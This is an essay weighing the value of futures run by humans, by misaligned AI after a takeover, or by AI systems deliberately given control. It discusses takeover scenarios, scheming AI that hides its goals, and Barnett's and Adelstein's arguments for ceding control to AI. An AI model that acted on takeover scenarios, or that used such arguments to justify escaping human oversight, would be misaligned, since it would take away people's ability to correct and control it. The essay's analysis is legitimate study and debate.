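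Yudkowsky's measure of distance provides a partial answer. Ants already try to keep their colonies alive, so curing the fungus serves a goal they have, even if they could never understand the medicine. The wish to travel near the speed of light is extremely distant, and a cautious AI wouldn't act on it. Humans are also better placed than ants, because we can ask questions, follow long explanations and say which kinds of change we would welcome. But the answer works by limiting what CEV does, so CEV would be a good guide to preventing disasters but a poor guide to the best use of a galaxy, which on a fussy view is where most of the value lies.

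### Whether other people's values are also a threat

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If an AI had nearly the right values but lacked our dislike of boredom, for example, it might replay one perfect experience forever. The same reasoning applies to any powerful optimiser. Two sets of values may agree about familiar situations because only those situations shaped them. An agent that searches a vastly larger range of possibilities for the highest score on one set will probably find something that scores badly on the other.

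In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks why this should make us fear only AI systems, since human values also differ. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life of bliss inside a simulation. Yudkowsky counts both as ways to lose nearly everything of value. In the PhilPapers survey, about 13% of philosophers said they would enter a machine offering such a life, and 77% said they would not. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree on a great deal today. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might empty it.

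Reflection doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect AI systems to have tangled motives that could settle into many different goals, because reality corrects false beliefs but not values. Carlsmith points out that human motives are tangled too. If small differences in motives would ruin the future, each of us could safely give absolute power only to our present self. We should fear nearly everyone else, and even our own future selves, who might change after reading a book or falling in love.

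Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than a worthless one. He wants to show what follows from the premises unless some further claim blocks it. One such claim is that humans would converge closely enough after reflection, but he regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that people's selfish desires would eventually be satisfied, leaving more resources for goals they share. He replies that we might be able to give AI systems desires that can be satisfied too.

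It also matters how quickly agreement breaks down at the extremes. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, and this pattern holds across all possible futures. If one of them rates a future six standard deviations above average, the other would rate it 5.4 above on average, so they would have little to fear from each other. The argument for fragility works only if the correlation collapses at the extremes, and, as Carlsmith notes, its defenders need to say much more about when and why this happens. Evidence that it doesn't happen between humans would also be some reason to worry less about AI systems with roughly human values.

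Defenders of CEV can reply that it need not maximise anything. Yudkowsky guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would favour a solution that was good enough, with emergency help for civilisation and a small set of background rules that everyone could learn. An AI of this kind wouldn't search the whole universe for the arrangement that scored highest on one person's values, so small differences in values would do much less damage. It would still need a great deal of power, even if it rarely used it, to stop anyone else from carrying out such a search.

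## AI systems whose values nobody chose

An AI could carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes only if its developers knew how to give it that goal. If they failed, control might pass to AI systems with goals that nobody intended, either because those systems seized power or because people gradually left the economy to them. Such a takeover would probably lead to an AI civilisation, whose value we have to estimate, whereas an asteroid strike would end civilisation. Discussions of AI risk often group the two because either could kill everyone, though a takeover might instead leave many people alive but powerless.

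### Takeover compared with extinction

Let V_human be the expected value of the future if humans stay in control, and V_AI its expected value if misaligned AI takes over. As before, extinction is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. A measure that lowers the probability of AI takeover by P, leaving humans in control instead, raises the expected value of the future by P · (V_human − V_AI). Suppose the measure lowers that probability by ten percentage points and V_human is 0.4, an average that includes futures in which one person or a small group has seized power.

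| V_AI | Gain from the measure | Compared with the gain if V_AI is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 125% |
| 0 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the risk of a fatal asteroid strike by ten points would gain 0.04 whatever V_AI was. Bostrom once told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) their first, second, third and fourth priority. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who describes his own inclinations as utilitarian, argues that people who apply this advice to AI confuse the end of civilisation with its replacement by another form of life. He is right that applying the advice to AI requires an extra premise, that V_AI is far below V_human.

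The formula covers only the long-run future, but the people alive at the time of a takeover also matter. On a totalist view, their deaths would be a tiny part of what was at stake, but on a person-affecting view they might be nearly all of it. Barnett thinks these deaths are the main reason an AI takeover that killed everyone would be bad, and he supports alignment research to prevent them. He has less sympathy for preserving the human species for its own sake, which he considers a form of discrimination. Anyone who gives substantial credence to a person-affecting view therefore has a strong reason to prevent a takeover, even if they accept everything Barnett says about the far future.

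### Moral status and good goals

People who sympathise with AI systems often confuse whether the systems matter morally with whether they would use power well. An AI system is a moral patient if it can be harmed or benefited in a way that matters for its own sake, for example because it can suffer. Its goals could be good or bad whether or not it is a moral patient.

| | Its goals lead to a good future | Its goals lead to a bad or worthless future |
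|---|---|---|
| The AI can suffer or be happy | Contented AI minds create societies full of other contented minds | Contented AI minds fill galaxies with miserable workers |
| The AI feels nothing | A machine without feelings creates happy populations | A machine without feelings turns galaxies into paperclips |

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2018 essay. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary drafted partly with language models, examines the essay in detail. Christiano thinks the AI's goals matter far more for the long run, because the systems that first take power may be a tiny fraction of the minds that ever exist, and their goals would determine what the others are like.

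Christiano worries that sympathy could lead people to hand over the future by mistake. Companies may soon be able to design AI systems to arouse sympathy, and a system with the goals of a soft-drinks corporation might seem more human than most humans do. Anyone who wanted to keep it from power would then look like a moral monster. He also worries that people will deny sympathy to AI systems that deserve it, since they have often treated such beings terribly in the past. The remedy for both mistakes is to decide whether an AI system deserves decent treatment separately from whether it should have power.

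The separation is less clear on some moral views. If it is good to satisfy any conscious being's preferences, a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers would have some value because its members would get what they wanted. Barnett compares their desire for paperclips to a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch, which is no nobler but still matters morally. Christiano doubts that there would be much value of this kind. If an AI wants some object to exist, and the object happens to have pleasant experiences, nobody is trying to make those experiences as good or as numerous as possible.

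### Christiano's good successors

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has a value of 0, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. Christiano was very unsure how often unaligned systems would come close to this standard. When he forced himself to guess, he said that the value of AI systems flourishing on their own terms might make up for about 25% of what we would lose by failing to align them, but that more thought could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%.

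Optimists often compare AI systems to children, whose parents are glad for them even when they grow up to want things their parents never imagined. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing profit, or some distorted version of it, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. He doesn't think either comparison settles the matter.

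He also rejects the view, common among alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. One of his reasons is the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty, who can offer him little in return, because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be uncomfortable if people on Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri. An unaligned AI may be in a similar position. We have all the power only because we got here first, and a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control to a strange but decent mind rather than run a serious risk of leaving nobody.

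He says the argument would be compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. As an example, he describes a way of building such an AI that he admits is hideously impractical. Engineers simulate an Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces intelligent beings with a civilisation. When the simulated people are slightly less advanced than we are, the engineers show them the real world and put them in charge. Because these people run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we live, they would soon overtake us and would face little threat from ecological disasters. They could also supervise any AI they built without being much slower than it.

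If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks such a shuffle would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by keeping their own planets and accepting new ones. The engineers would therefore test whether the simulated people would hand over control in the same circumstances, and give power only to those who would. If one civilisation in ten passed, the engineers would have to run about ten simulations.

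He adds a reason for selfish people to cooperate. If civilisations commonly ran such tests, we couldn't be confident that we weren't inside one. Generosity towards the people we simulated might then persuade our own simulators to let us out.

In the discussion that followed, a critic objected to the test. A perfect simulation of a civilisation must use less computing power than its host has, and any civilisation simulated inside it must use less still. If each host insisted on watching the whole process, control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations. So the engineers would have to predict how the simulated people would behave without running everything those people would run, which might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that engineers who could rerun evolution could test the same people under many conditions and ask some of them to explain the rest. They could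 also show someone the faked result of an expensive experiment, using little more computing power than it takes to simulate one brain.

That reply addresses the cost better than it addresses deception. Simulated people who suspected they were being tested would have a strong reason to behave well until they had power. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* mentions this problem and notes that the simulated people could suffer in ways that matter morally. A rerun of evolution might contain hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease, and the engineers would have to run it several times.

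The thought experiment makes it plausible that some unaligned minds would be good successors. We can infer much less from it about the AI systems that companies are likely to build, which would not have evolved, raised families or had to live together for thousands of years. Christiano tried to work out how much such differences matter, and doubted that a civilisation would become less valuable if its simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones or if the engineers nudged some chance events in favour of life. A company's training process differs from our history far more than those simulations would.

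### Why an aligned AI keeps more options open

Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if people could build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could take as long as they liked to study whether to hand over control, and do so later if that turned out to be right. If they handed control to an unaligned AI first and that turned out to be a mistake, it might not give control back.

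Suppose humans would create a value of 0.3 with the galaxies if they kept control, and a particular AI design would create either 0.6 or 0, with equal probability. Handing control to the AI immediately has an expected value of 0.3, the same as never handing it over. If an aligned AI could first find out what the design would do, people could hand over control only in the good case and keep it otherwise, which would raise the expected value to 0.45.

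Barnett objected in the discussion of his essay that this favours human values arbitrarily. Options are valuable to a utilitarian only if the people holding them would choose roughly as a utilitarian would. He also denied that delay keeps everything as it is, because the present generation will die and its successors will have their own values. His first objection lowers the expected value of keeping the option but doesn't remove its advantage. If people learned that the AI design was good but still refused to hand over control in half of such cases, the expected value would be 0.375, which is still better than 0.3. The option would be worthless only if people would never use it well.

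### Barnett's case that alignment may make little difference

Impartial utilitarians care about how much happiness or satisfaction there is, regardless of whether humans or machines have it. If an AI civilisation would contain as much as a human one, they have no long-run reason to prefer the human one. Barnett thinks this is plausible enough to make the value of alignment very uncertain from a total utilitarian's point of view, and perhaps close to zero.

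He expects unaligned AI systems to be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a very primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too. If consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds, it may be hard to build an AI civilisation without it.

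Barnett also expects these systems to have fairly familiar values, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. He sees little reason to expect values as odd as a desire for paperclips, though an AI could learn our concepts without adopting our preferences. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be happy to bring unaligned AI systems into the legal system and give them some control of the future, much as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values.

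The other half of Barnett's case is that humans are poor utilitarians. Few want to create new happy beings for their own sake, many would rather protect wilderness than fill it with valuable minds, and most eat meat despite the suffering it causes. He predicts that if developers solved alignment, people would use AI mainly to raise their own consumption. He cites 2019 figures showing that a typical American household devoted about 3.1% of its spending to voluntary gifts and charity. A small population of very rich humans might also produce less total welfare than a vast population of AI systems with modest incomes.

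These observations about human behaviour are hard to dispute, and they count against the view that human control is obviously good by utilitarian standards. They don't show that AI control would be as good as human control, because a civilisation's typical member may have little influence on how much value the civilisation produces.

### What each side would do with the galaxies

A critic replied to Barnett that most of the value in a rich future would come from people who deliberately try to create it. They could search for the best possible lives and run them as efficiently as possible, whereas consumption would produce good experiences only as a by-product. Suppose, for illustration, that altruistic humans use 5% of all resources and produce 1 unit of value per unit of resources, while everyone else produces 0.001 as a by-product. The altruists then create about 98% of the total value.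 An AI civilisation with the same by-products, but where altruists use only 1% of resources, would be worth about a fifth as much. To equal the human total, its by-products would have to be about 40 times as valuable as the human ones.

Barnett answered that selfish behaviour can produce value just as efficiently, because a utilitarian should be as pleased when an AI gives itself an intensely good experience as when it gives that experience to someone else. This is correct, and it would matter a lot if AI systems mainly wanted to feel good. The critic thought present training methods were more likely to produce systems that wanted certain outcomes in the world and had no particular interest in their own experiences. Selfish beings might also have little desire to multiply, and ten billion people, however happy, would be a tiny fraction of the population the galaxies could support.

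In the copy of the discussion attached to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the same critic suggests that selfish humans might compete over status goods such as land on Earth, bidding up its price enormously but leaving distant galaxies almost untouched. He thinks computing power is an unlikely status symbol unless people reflect heavily on their values, in which case he would also expect them to become more altruistic. If he is right, altruists could end up with most of the universe because few others wanted it. Forethought's doubts about whether wealth makes people more altruistic are a reason for caution.

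Another critic offered a small model of why a utilitarian should expect to do better under humans. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values that use ordinary human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism, and gives each an equal share of influence, so utilitarianism gets 1/1,000 of the future. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, chosen at random. It has an S in a million chance of including utilitarianism, which would then get 1/S of the influence. Utilitarianism's expected share is therefore one in a million whatever S is, a thousandth of its share under human control.

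The model's weak assumption is that the AI's values are drawn at random, since an AI that learned from human writing might pick up human values along with human concepts. If there is a 50% chance that its values are a fair sample of those humans hold, and they are otherwise random, utilitarianism's expected share is just over 1/2,000, about half of what it would get under humans. The model therefore leaves open the main question of how faithfully training passes on people's values as well as their knowledge.

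The two men also disagreed about why anyone becomes a utilitarian. Barnett thinks creating good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious being would arrive at. His critic thinks it matters that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for one another. Pain may have evolved because a single brain had to do both the learning and the thinking. In the usual AI training method, a separate procedure adjusts the system after each attempt, and the system never receives the score as something it could experience. Barnett replied that AI systems might turn out more conscious than we are, or more utilitarian. Both are possible, but his critic was right that having possibilities in each direction doesn't make them equally likely.

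Barnett's best point in this exchange was that our human descendants' values will also differ from ours. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, and a person who fears any change of values should also fear the next few centuries of ordinary human history. The critic accepted that this was some cause for worry, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with AIs, because future humans would share much more of his background.

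### What a takeover would reveal

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman said that alignment researchers, himself included, had thought too little about whether aligned AI would lead to a better world by their own values. He asked them whether the value of a world created by misaligned AI "rounds to zero" or would still be substantially positive. One respondent said the comparison should be with AI systems that had succeeded in taking power, not with unaligned systems in general. Developers would presumably have tried to prevent a takeover, so a successful one would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong.

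The fact that an AI system seized power could be strong evidence that its values are alien. Suppose that 80% of the AI systems people might build would have broadly human values and 20% would have alien ones. If the first group had a 2% chance of seizing power and the second a 20% chance, only about 29% of successful takeovers would be by systems with broadly human values. Someone who judges the value of a takeover by the friendly behaviour of ordinary AI systems would miss this. The evidence is weaker if AI systems gain control gradually by acquiring wealth lawfully, because they would not have had to overpower anyone.

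The same person guessed that control by humanity as a whole would achieve about two thirds of the value he could achieve by controlling everything himself after reflection, and that control by misaligned AI would achieve about a ninth. These guesses, in which he had very little confidence, make V_AI about a sixth of V_human. They leave out what either civilisation might gain from "acausal trade", a speculative kind of cooperation in which distant civilisations that can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. He thought such trade might account for half the value of an AI-controlled future. Another participant thought misaligned AI's influence on distant civilisations could just as easily be harmful, and that the total value of its control was probably negative.

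| Estimate | V_AI as a share of V_human | Gain from preventing takeover, compared with V_AI at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett, for total utilitarians | Plausibly about 100% | About 0% |
| Christiano's guess | 25% | 75% |
| One answer to Neyman | About 17% | 83% |
| Another answer to Neyman | Below 0 | Over 100% |

None of these figures is based on measurements, and the people who gave them have different moral views, so averaging them would be a mistake. But everyone in the table except Barnett thinks preventing a takeover would gain at least three quarters as much as it would if the AI civilisation were worthless. The arguments about deliberate altruism and about what a takeover would reveal both favour that view.

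The stakes also depend on how narrow the range of good futures is. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of reaching the best future, which is worth 1, and misaligned AI has a 2% chance. On a fussy view where failures are worth 0.01, human control is worth about 0.11 and AI control about 0.03. On an easygoing view, human failures might be worth 0.9 and AI failures 0.5, which gives 0.91 and 0.51. Human control is nearly four times as good as AI control on the fussy view and less than twice as good on the easygoing one, but the absolute gap is about five times larger on the easygoing one. A person can therefore believe that most human futures would also lose nearly all achievable value, and still think human control is far better than AI control.

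### Suffering through indifference

An AI civilisation could be worse than no civilisation at all, even if the AI were not cruel. Pain probably evolved because it is an effective way to control behaviour, and an AI that needed billions of robots or software workers might find pain useful for the same reason. Evolution also gave humans empathy, which gives us some protection against inflicting pain on a vast scale. A single dominant AI would not have needed empathy to get along with equals. If it attached no value to avoiding suffering, it would accept any amount that made its workers slightly more efficient.

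How much suffering an indifferent AI might create depends on which systems can suffer. If suffering requires a particular and complicated model of oneself, the AI might rarely create it. If very simple programs can suffer, the AI could create suffering constantly and have no reason to check whether it was doing so.

One person who answered Neyman guessed that, for the same amount of computation, the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best ones are good. An AI that used 2% of its resources to create the best possible experiences would then cancel all that value by using 0.4% to create the worst. But he thought that suffering produced as a side effect would be much less intense than suffering that was deliberately maximised. If it were a hundredth as bad as the worst possible, the AI would have to use 40% of its resources in ways that caused it to cancel the same good. For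 a negative utilitarian, no amount of good would compensate for suffering, so almost any suffering would make V_AI negative.

Human control carries some risk of suffering too. Barnett points out that if the capacity to suffer made AI systems more productive, people who wanted cheap goods might tolerate it, as they tolerate factory farms. An AI that cared only about humans could be as indifferent to the suffering of other minds as one that cared about nobody. The case for preventing an AI takeover therefore depends on how much more suffering misaligned AI would cause than humans would. Under human control, many people would object to the suffering, and preventing it might cost a rich civilisation very little.

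### Displacing other civilisations

The calculations so far have assumed that the universe would stay empty if civilisation on Earth ended, but aliens might eventually use some of the same galaxies. Suppose they would reach half of what we could reach, and would achieve 0.3 with a whole universe's resources. Human extinction would then leave a future worth 0.15, so a misaligned AI that occupied everything first and achieved only 0.1 would be worse than extinction. This is consistent with the view of one of Neyman's respondents, who considered misaligned AI somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, but considerably better than nobody ever using the resources of distant galaxies.

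Someone who accepted this would prefer a disaster that only destroyed humanity to one that also sent a worthless AI civilisation into space. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since first contact is billions of years away in the models that Finnveden and colleagues favour, and we know nothing about what aliens would value. The effect also doesn't change the comparison between AI and human control if a human civilisation would expand just as far, because it would displace the same aliens and their lost 0.15 would cancel out of V_human − V_AI.

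## Handing control to AI systems that reason about ethics

People could also choose to give AI systems control. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for handing control to systems that change their priorities in response to good moral arguments. He accepts that this would disempower humans in one sense. He compares it to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to the people they elect, though voters can remove them at the next election.

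### Virtue, competence and speed

Adelstein gives three reasons to expect better decisions from AI systems. The first is that they could be more virtuous than people. Human character evolved without any moral aim, so even decent people have only so much compassion or honesty. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, and he sees no comparable limit on how good such systems could be. He thinks today's models are already kinder and more reflective than people. If Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This comparison relies heavily on how models answer questions, whereas a president's faults tend to appear under pressure or when there is something to gain.

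The second reason is competence. A civilisation with superintelligence would have to divide up space without wasting resources in a race, and guard against small groups whose weapons could threaten whole galaxies. Making these decisions well would require answering difficult questions of fact as well as having good values.

The third argument is that technology may advance too quickly for humans to decide in time. This is in tension with the rest of the proposal, because a rushed handoff leaves little time to examine the systems. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that if people are badly rushed and can't get more time, full deference to AI systems only slightly above the minimum level of capability is probably the best strategy left. But the post describes the risks as huge and says that more time would be far better. It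 also mostly assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals, although it counts scheming as a large part of the difficulty.

Adelstein rejects the obvious compromise, in which AI systems advise and humans decide. Giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. People also tend to ignore moral advice they dislike, and few who decide that eating meat is wrong stop eating it. The errors that remain after good advice will therefore tend to be the ones people least want to correct.

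He is probably right about advice, but the chess comparison is weaker. A chess game has a result, so a beginner can learn when to trust the champion, but nothing comparable settles a moral dispute. A human veto would also protect against an adviser with bad aims, which is a different problem from poor judgement.

### Why the systems should revise their values

A competent and loyal AI system could still preserve our moral mistakes. Past societies commonly practised torture, fought unnecessary wars or oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion. Adelstein thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society to avoid serious moral error.

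One possible error in present human values is the neglect of wild animals, which make up almost all of the beings now able to suffer. Most people have never thought about these animals' suffering. Digital minds may one day be far more numerous, and if people gave them as little thought, there could be vast suffering that nobody intended. An AI system that copied present human values would probably copy this neglect, while one that made decisions on explicitly moral grounds would at least consider whether such suffering matters.

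Adelstein also points out that people already accept something similar with future generations. They know their descendants will disagree with them about morality, but most would oppose a scheme to prevent it. But descendants inherit human emotions and grow up among people who can argue with them. The case for AI systems that revise their values therefore depends on whether their reflection would correct more mistakes than it introduced.

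### Six conditions

Adelstein would hand over most critical decisions only to AI systems that met six conditions.

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** They care about finding the moral truth, sometimes hold moral views that people don't, and change their minds in response to evidence. Surveys of professional philosophers and specially designed benchmarks could test this.
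- **No lock-in.** They are willing to change their values, and would not make their present ones permanent without a strong reason to think them correct.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are fairly stable and change only for good reasons. He says that current systems lack this.
- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions they are given. A small advantage over humans might justify handing over some important decisions, but only an immense one would justify handing over most of them.
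- **Testing.** They have done well with lower stakes, for example by running a company. There should also be a period in which humans make the major decisions mostly in consultation with them.

The first two conditions are hard to check together. Suppose a system that has always behaved well concludes that people should stop protecting wilderness, because most wild animals have bad lives. This could be a moral discovery or the first visible sign of a defect in training. In the comments on the essay at Forethought, one reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would ever endorse a different morality. Adelstein's definition allows an answer, since a system built to seek the truth is doing what its makers intended when it disagrees with them. But its makers would still need to distinguish the disagreements they intended from those they didn't.

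Another commenter worried that a company or state could build a truly virtuous AI, wait until people had put it in charge, and then rewrite it to gain control of every institution at once. Adelstein replied that he supports handoff only to virtuous systems, but a system's virtue at the time of the handoff doesn't protect it from later tampering. His essay has a better answer, which is that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree on the plan while human and AI investigators check for collusion. This would make tampering harder, but the list still needs a seventh condition, that nobody can secretly alter the systems once they are in charge.

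### What a successful handoff would be worth

Adelstein compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, civilisation uses its resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, it follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody directs civilisation according to any particular moral view, much as nobody does now. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise one. An unguided world would then be worth less than 1% of an optimal one.

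The first gap depends on the correct moral view being fussy. The second reflects his belief that future technology will allow enormous value, but only if people deliberately try to create it. A compromise world might fill distant space with digital minds that are very well off on every theory of welfare, and he finds it hard to imagine an unguided civilisation doing this.

He expects a well-conducted handoff to produce an optimal world if moral realism is true and a compromise world if it is false. Without a handoff, he expects an unguided world. Suppose realism is true, extinction is worth 0, the optimum is worth 1 and an unguided world is worth 0.01. Let p be the chance that a handoff produces the optimum, and n the chance that it produces something as bad as the optimum is good, worth −1. If every other result is worth 0, the expected value of the handoff is p − n, and it beats an unguided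 world when

p − n > 0.01

| Chance of the optimum, p | Chance of an equally large disvalue, n | p − n | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | Handoff |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Handoff |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.005 | Unguided world |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 | Unguided world |

If failure is never worse than extinction, even a 2% chance of success makes the handoff twice as good as an unguided world. The handoff becomes worse than the unguided world only when the risk of disaster is nearly as large as the chance of success. Less extreme disasters count proportionally less, so a 10% chance of an outcome worth −0.1 has the same effect as a 1% chance of one worth −1.

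The low threshold depends on the assumption that refusing a handoff would certainly lead to an unguided world. If humans who kept control had a 5% chance of reaching the optimum some other way, and otherwise got an unguided world, keeping control would be worth about 0.06, so a handoff would be better only if p − n exceeded 0.06. MacAskill's estimate that surviving futures would be worth less than 10% of the best feasible future could raise the threshold to nearly 0.10. The threshold is also sensitive to the two ratios because they are multiplied together. Raising each from 10% to 30% would increase the value of an unguided world from 0.01 to 0.09.

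Whether moral realism is true matters even more. If it is false, a successful handoff produces only a compromise world, worth at most 0.1, so the handoff's expected value is at most 0.1p − n. With a 50% chance of success, a handoff would beat an unguided world only if the chance of disaster were below 4%, compared with 49% if realism is true. People who doubt that there are moral truths should therefore demand much stronger safeguards before a handoff, even if they accept all of Adelstein's other estimates.

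### Following the moral truth, if there is one

Adelstein would tell the systems to follow the moral truth if there is one and a compromise otherwise. This resembles a passage he approves of in Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes there that Claude will follow the true, universal ethics if one exists. If none does, Claude should follow any privileged consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways their followers endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the document's own ideals, such as honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

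Adelstein would ask the AI systems which part of the instruction applied, once there was good evidence of their philosophical ability. A system that could discover moral truths should also be able to discover whether there are any. He would have the systems ignore "truths" that are only facts about how people use moral words, because such facts give nobody a deep reason to act.

However, an AI system might remain unsure for a long time. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that moral realism and totalism are both true, and a 40% chance that there are no moral truths. The instruction doesn't specify whether it should act on totalism or on the compromise. A commenter at Forethought raised this problem, arguing that the system would have to pursue both aims until it settled the question, and that nobody knows how much weight to give each. A rule for moral uncertainty, such as averaging or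 a moral parliament, would settle how the system should act. But the choice of rule could determine what happens to most of the galaxies, so the people designing the handoff would need to choose one or say who should.

The same reader doubted that anyone has the information needed for the compromise. He said that people often tell him why he voted for Brexit and are always wrong. A superintelligence could ask better questions, but if people's answers depended on how it asked, it would face the same difficulties as CEV.

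### Whether the result would be alien to us

Many people care about particular things, such as their families or the natural world, but don't want to promote whatever turns out to be good. They might reasonably fear that an AI system in control would discover a moral truth and act on it. Adelstein gives several replies, one of which proposes a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems direct the use of distant space.

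His most forceful reply is that unfamiliar values will emerge whether or not humans hand over control. If humans tried to keep control for ever, competition would push them to rely on more capable AI systems, and their own values would change over the centuries. If AI systems took over without any moral guidance, the values that spread most efficiently would become dominant. People could avoid such changes only by locking in something close to present values, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society.

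Values will change even if humans stay in control, but that doesn't make every change equally acceptable. Changing them gradually over a thousand years, with each generation able to debate and resist each step, might be more acceptable than abandoning them in an afternoon because of an AI's argument. People might also make the most important decisions about space before their values had changed much.

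Another reply appeals to what we would want if we knew more. Someone about to drink poisoned water has a reason to stop, because they wouldn't want it if they knew about the poison. Similarly, if some things are objectively worth caring about, our wiser selves would care about them, so we have a reason to pursue them now. One commenter asked an AI system to criticise the essay and posted the result, which included the objection that learning about the poison doesn't change your basic aim of staying alive, whereas moral reflection might replace your basic aims. A moral realist can answer that mistaken aims should be replaced, but someone who isn't already a realist has no reason to agree.

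Adelstein also thinks the worry applies to few people, because those who believe in moral truths usually care about them whatever they turn out to be. This is hard to reconcile with his argument against leaving humans in charge, where he says that people have little abstract moral motivation and lose interest when a moral conclusion sounds strange. If so, many people who sincerely promised to follow the moral truth would change their minds when they heard what it was.

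Anti-realists may instead fear that reflection will make an AI's values neater and less human. For instance, an AI might accept an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives to resolve a contradiction among its principles. Adelstein replies that if rationality requires coherence, we should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, philosophically skilled AI systems will see no need for it. The second claim is too optimistic. Developers might reward systematic theories during training because philosophers admire them, and the systems could then value coherence even if rationality doesn't require it.

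Even if humans and AI systems agreed about ethics, it could still matter who held power. Suppose both concluded that each agent should serve its own interests and cooperate only with others strong enough to offer something in return. Humans could live quite comfortably by that principle if they were in control, but AI systems in control would cooperate with one another and have no reason to include humans.

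### Whether anyone can check moral reasoning

Handing control to reflective AI is attractive only if the AI reflects well, and nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check it against. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. To estimate p from this, we would also need the chances that developers build such systems, that the systems are aligned, and that people put them in control. If those chances were 50%, 70% and 50%, p would be about 0.1. That would be far above 0.01, but not far above what humans might achieve without a handoff.

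Adelstein points out that humans know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction and gave us some skill at philosophy as a by-product, so developers who aimed directly at that skill might do better. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick. Clay and Ontiveros similarly argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI will probably speed up philosophical progress a great deal, and that it could affect the field about as much as the invention of writing did. However, they are discussing tools that philosophers would help to develop, and such tools could be useful without being good at governing.

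Adelstein rates current models as worse at philosophy than doctoral students in the field but better than most undergraduates. At a minimum, he expects later models to become somewhat better than the best human philosophers. He admits that this alone would probably lose most of the future's potential value, because the best human philosophers are far from agreeing. General superintelligence might bring philosophical ability, but it might also only make a system's beliefs more consistent without correcting its mistaken starting points. He therefore describes two methods of going further.

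The first is a ladder in which each generation of AI systems grades the next. Human philosophers would grade the first systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they could produce. Developers would use the grades to train systems that reason slightly better than the graders, and those systems would become the next graders. Several separate ladders could run at once, and people could place more trust in conclusions that all of them reached.

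On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. The risk of failure compounds with each generation. If each has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that those standards survive 20 generations is only about 36%, and at 99% it is about 82%. The humans who start the process can't inspect the later generations, so they may never learn that a step has failed. Running several separate processes would catch independent errors but not a flaw they all shared, such as a tendency to produce arguments that graders find persuasive.

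The second method comes from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. Some might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and others on simple general principles. Developers would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those systems about ethics. Adelstein considers this arguably the most promising plan. But two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether a strong intuition should overrule a simple moral theory. Selecting for forecasting skill would then eliminate careless reasoners but leave the most important disagreements unresolved.

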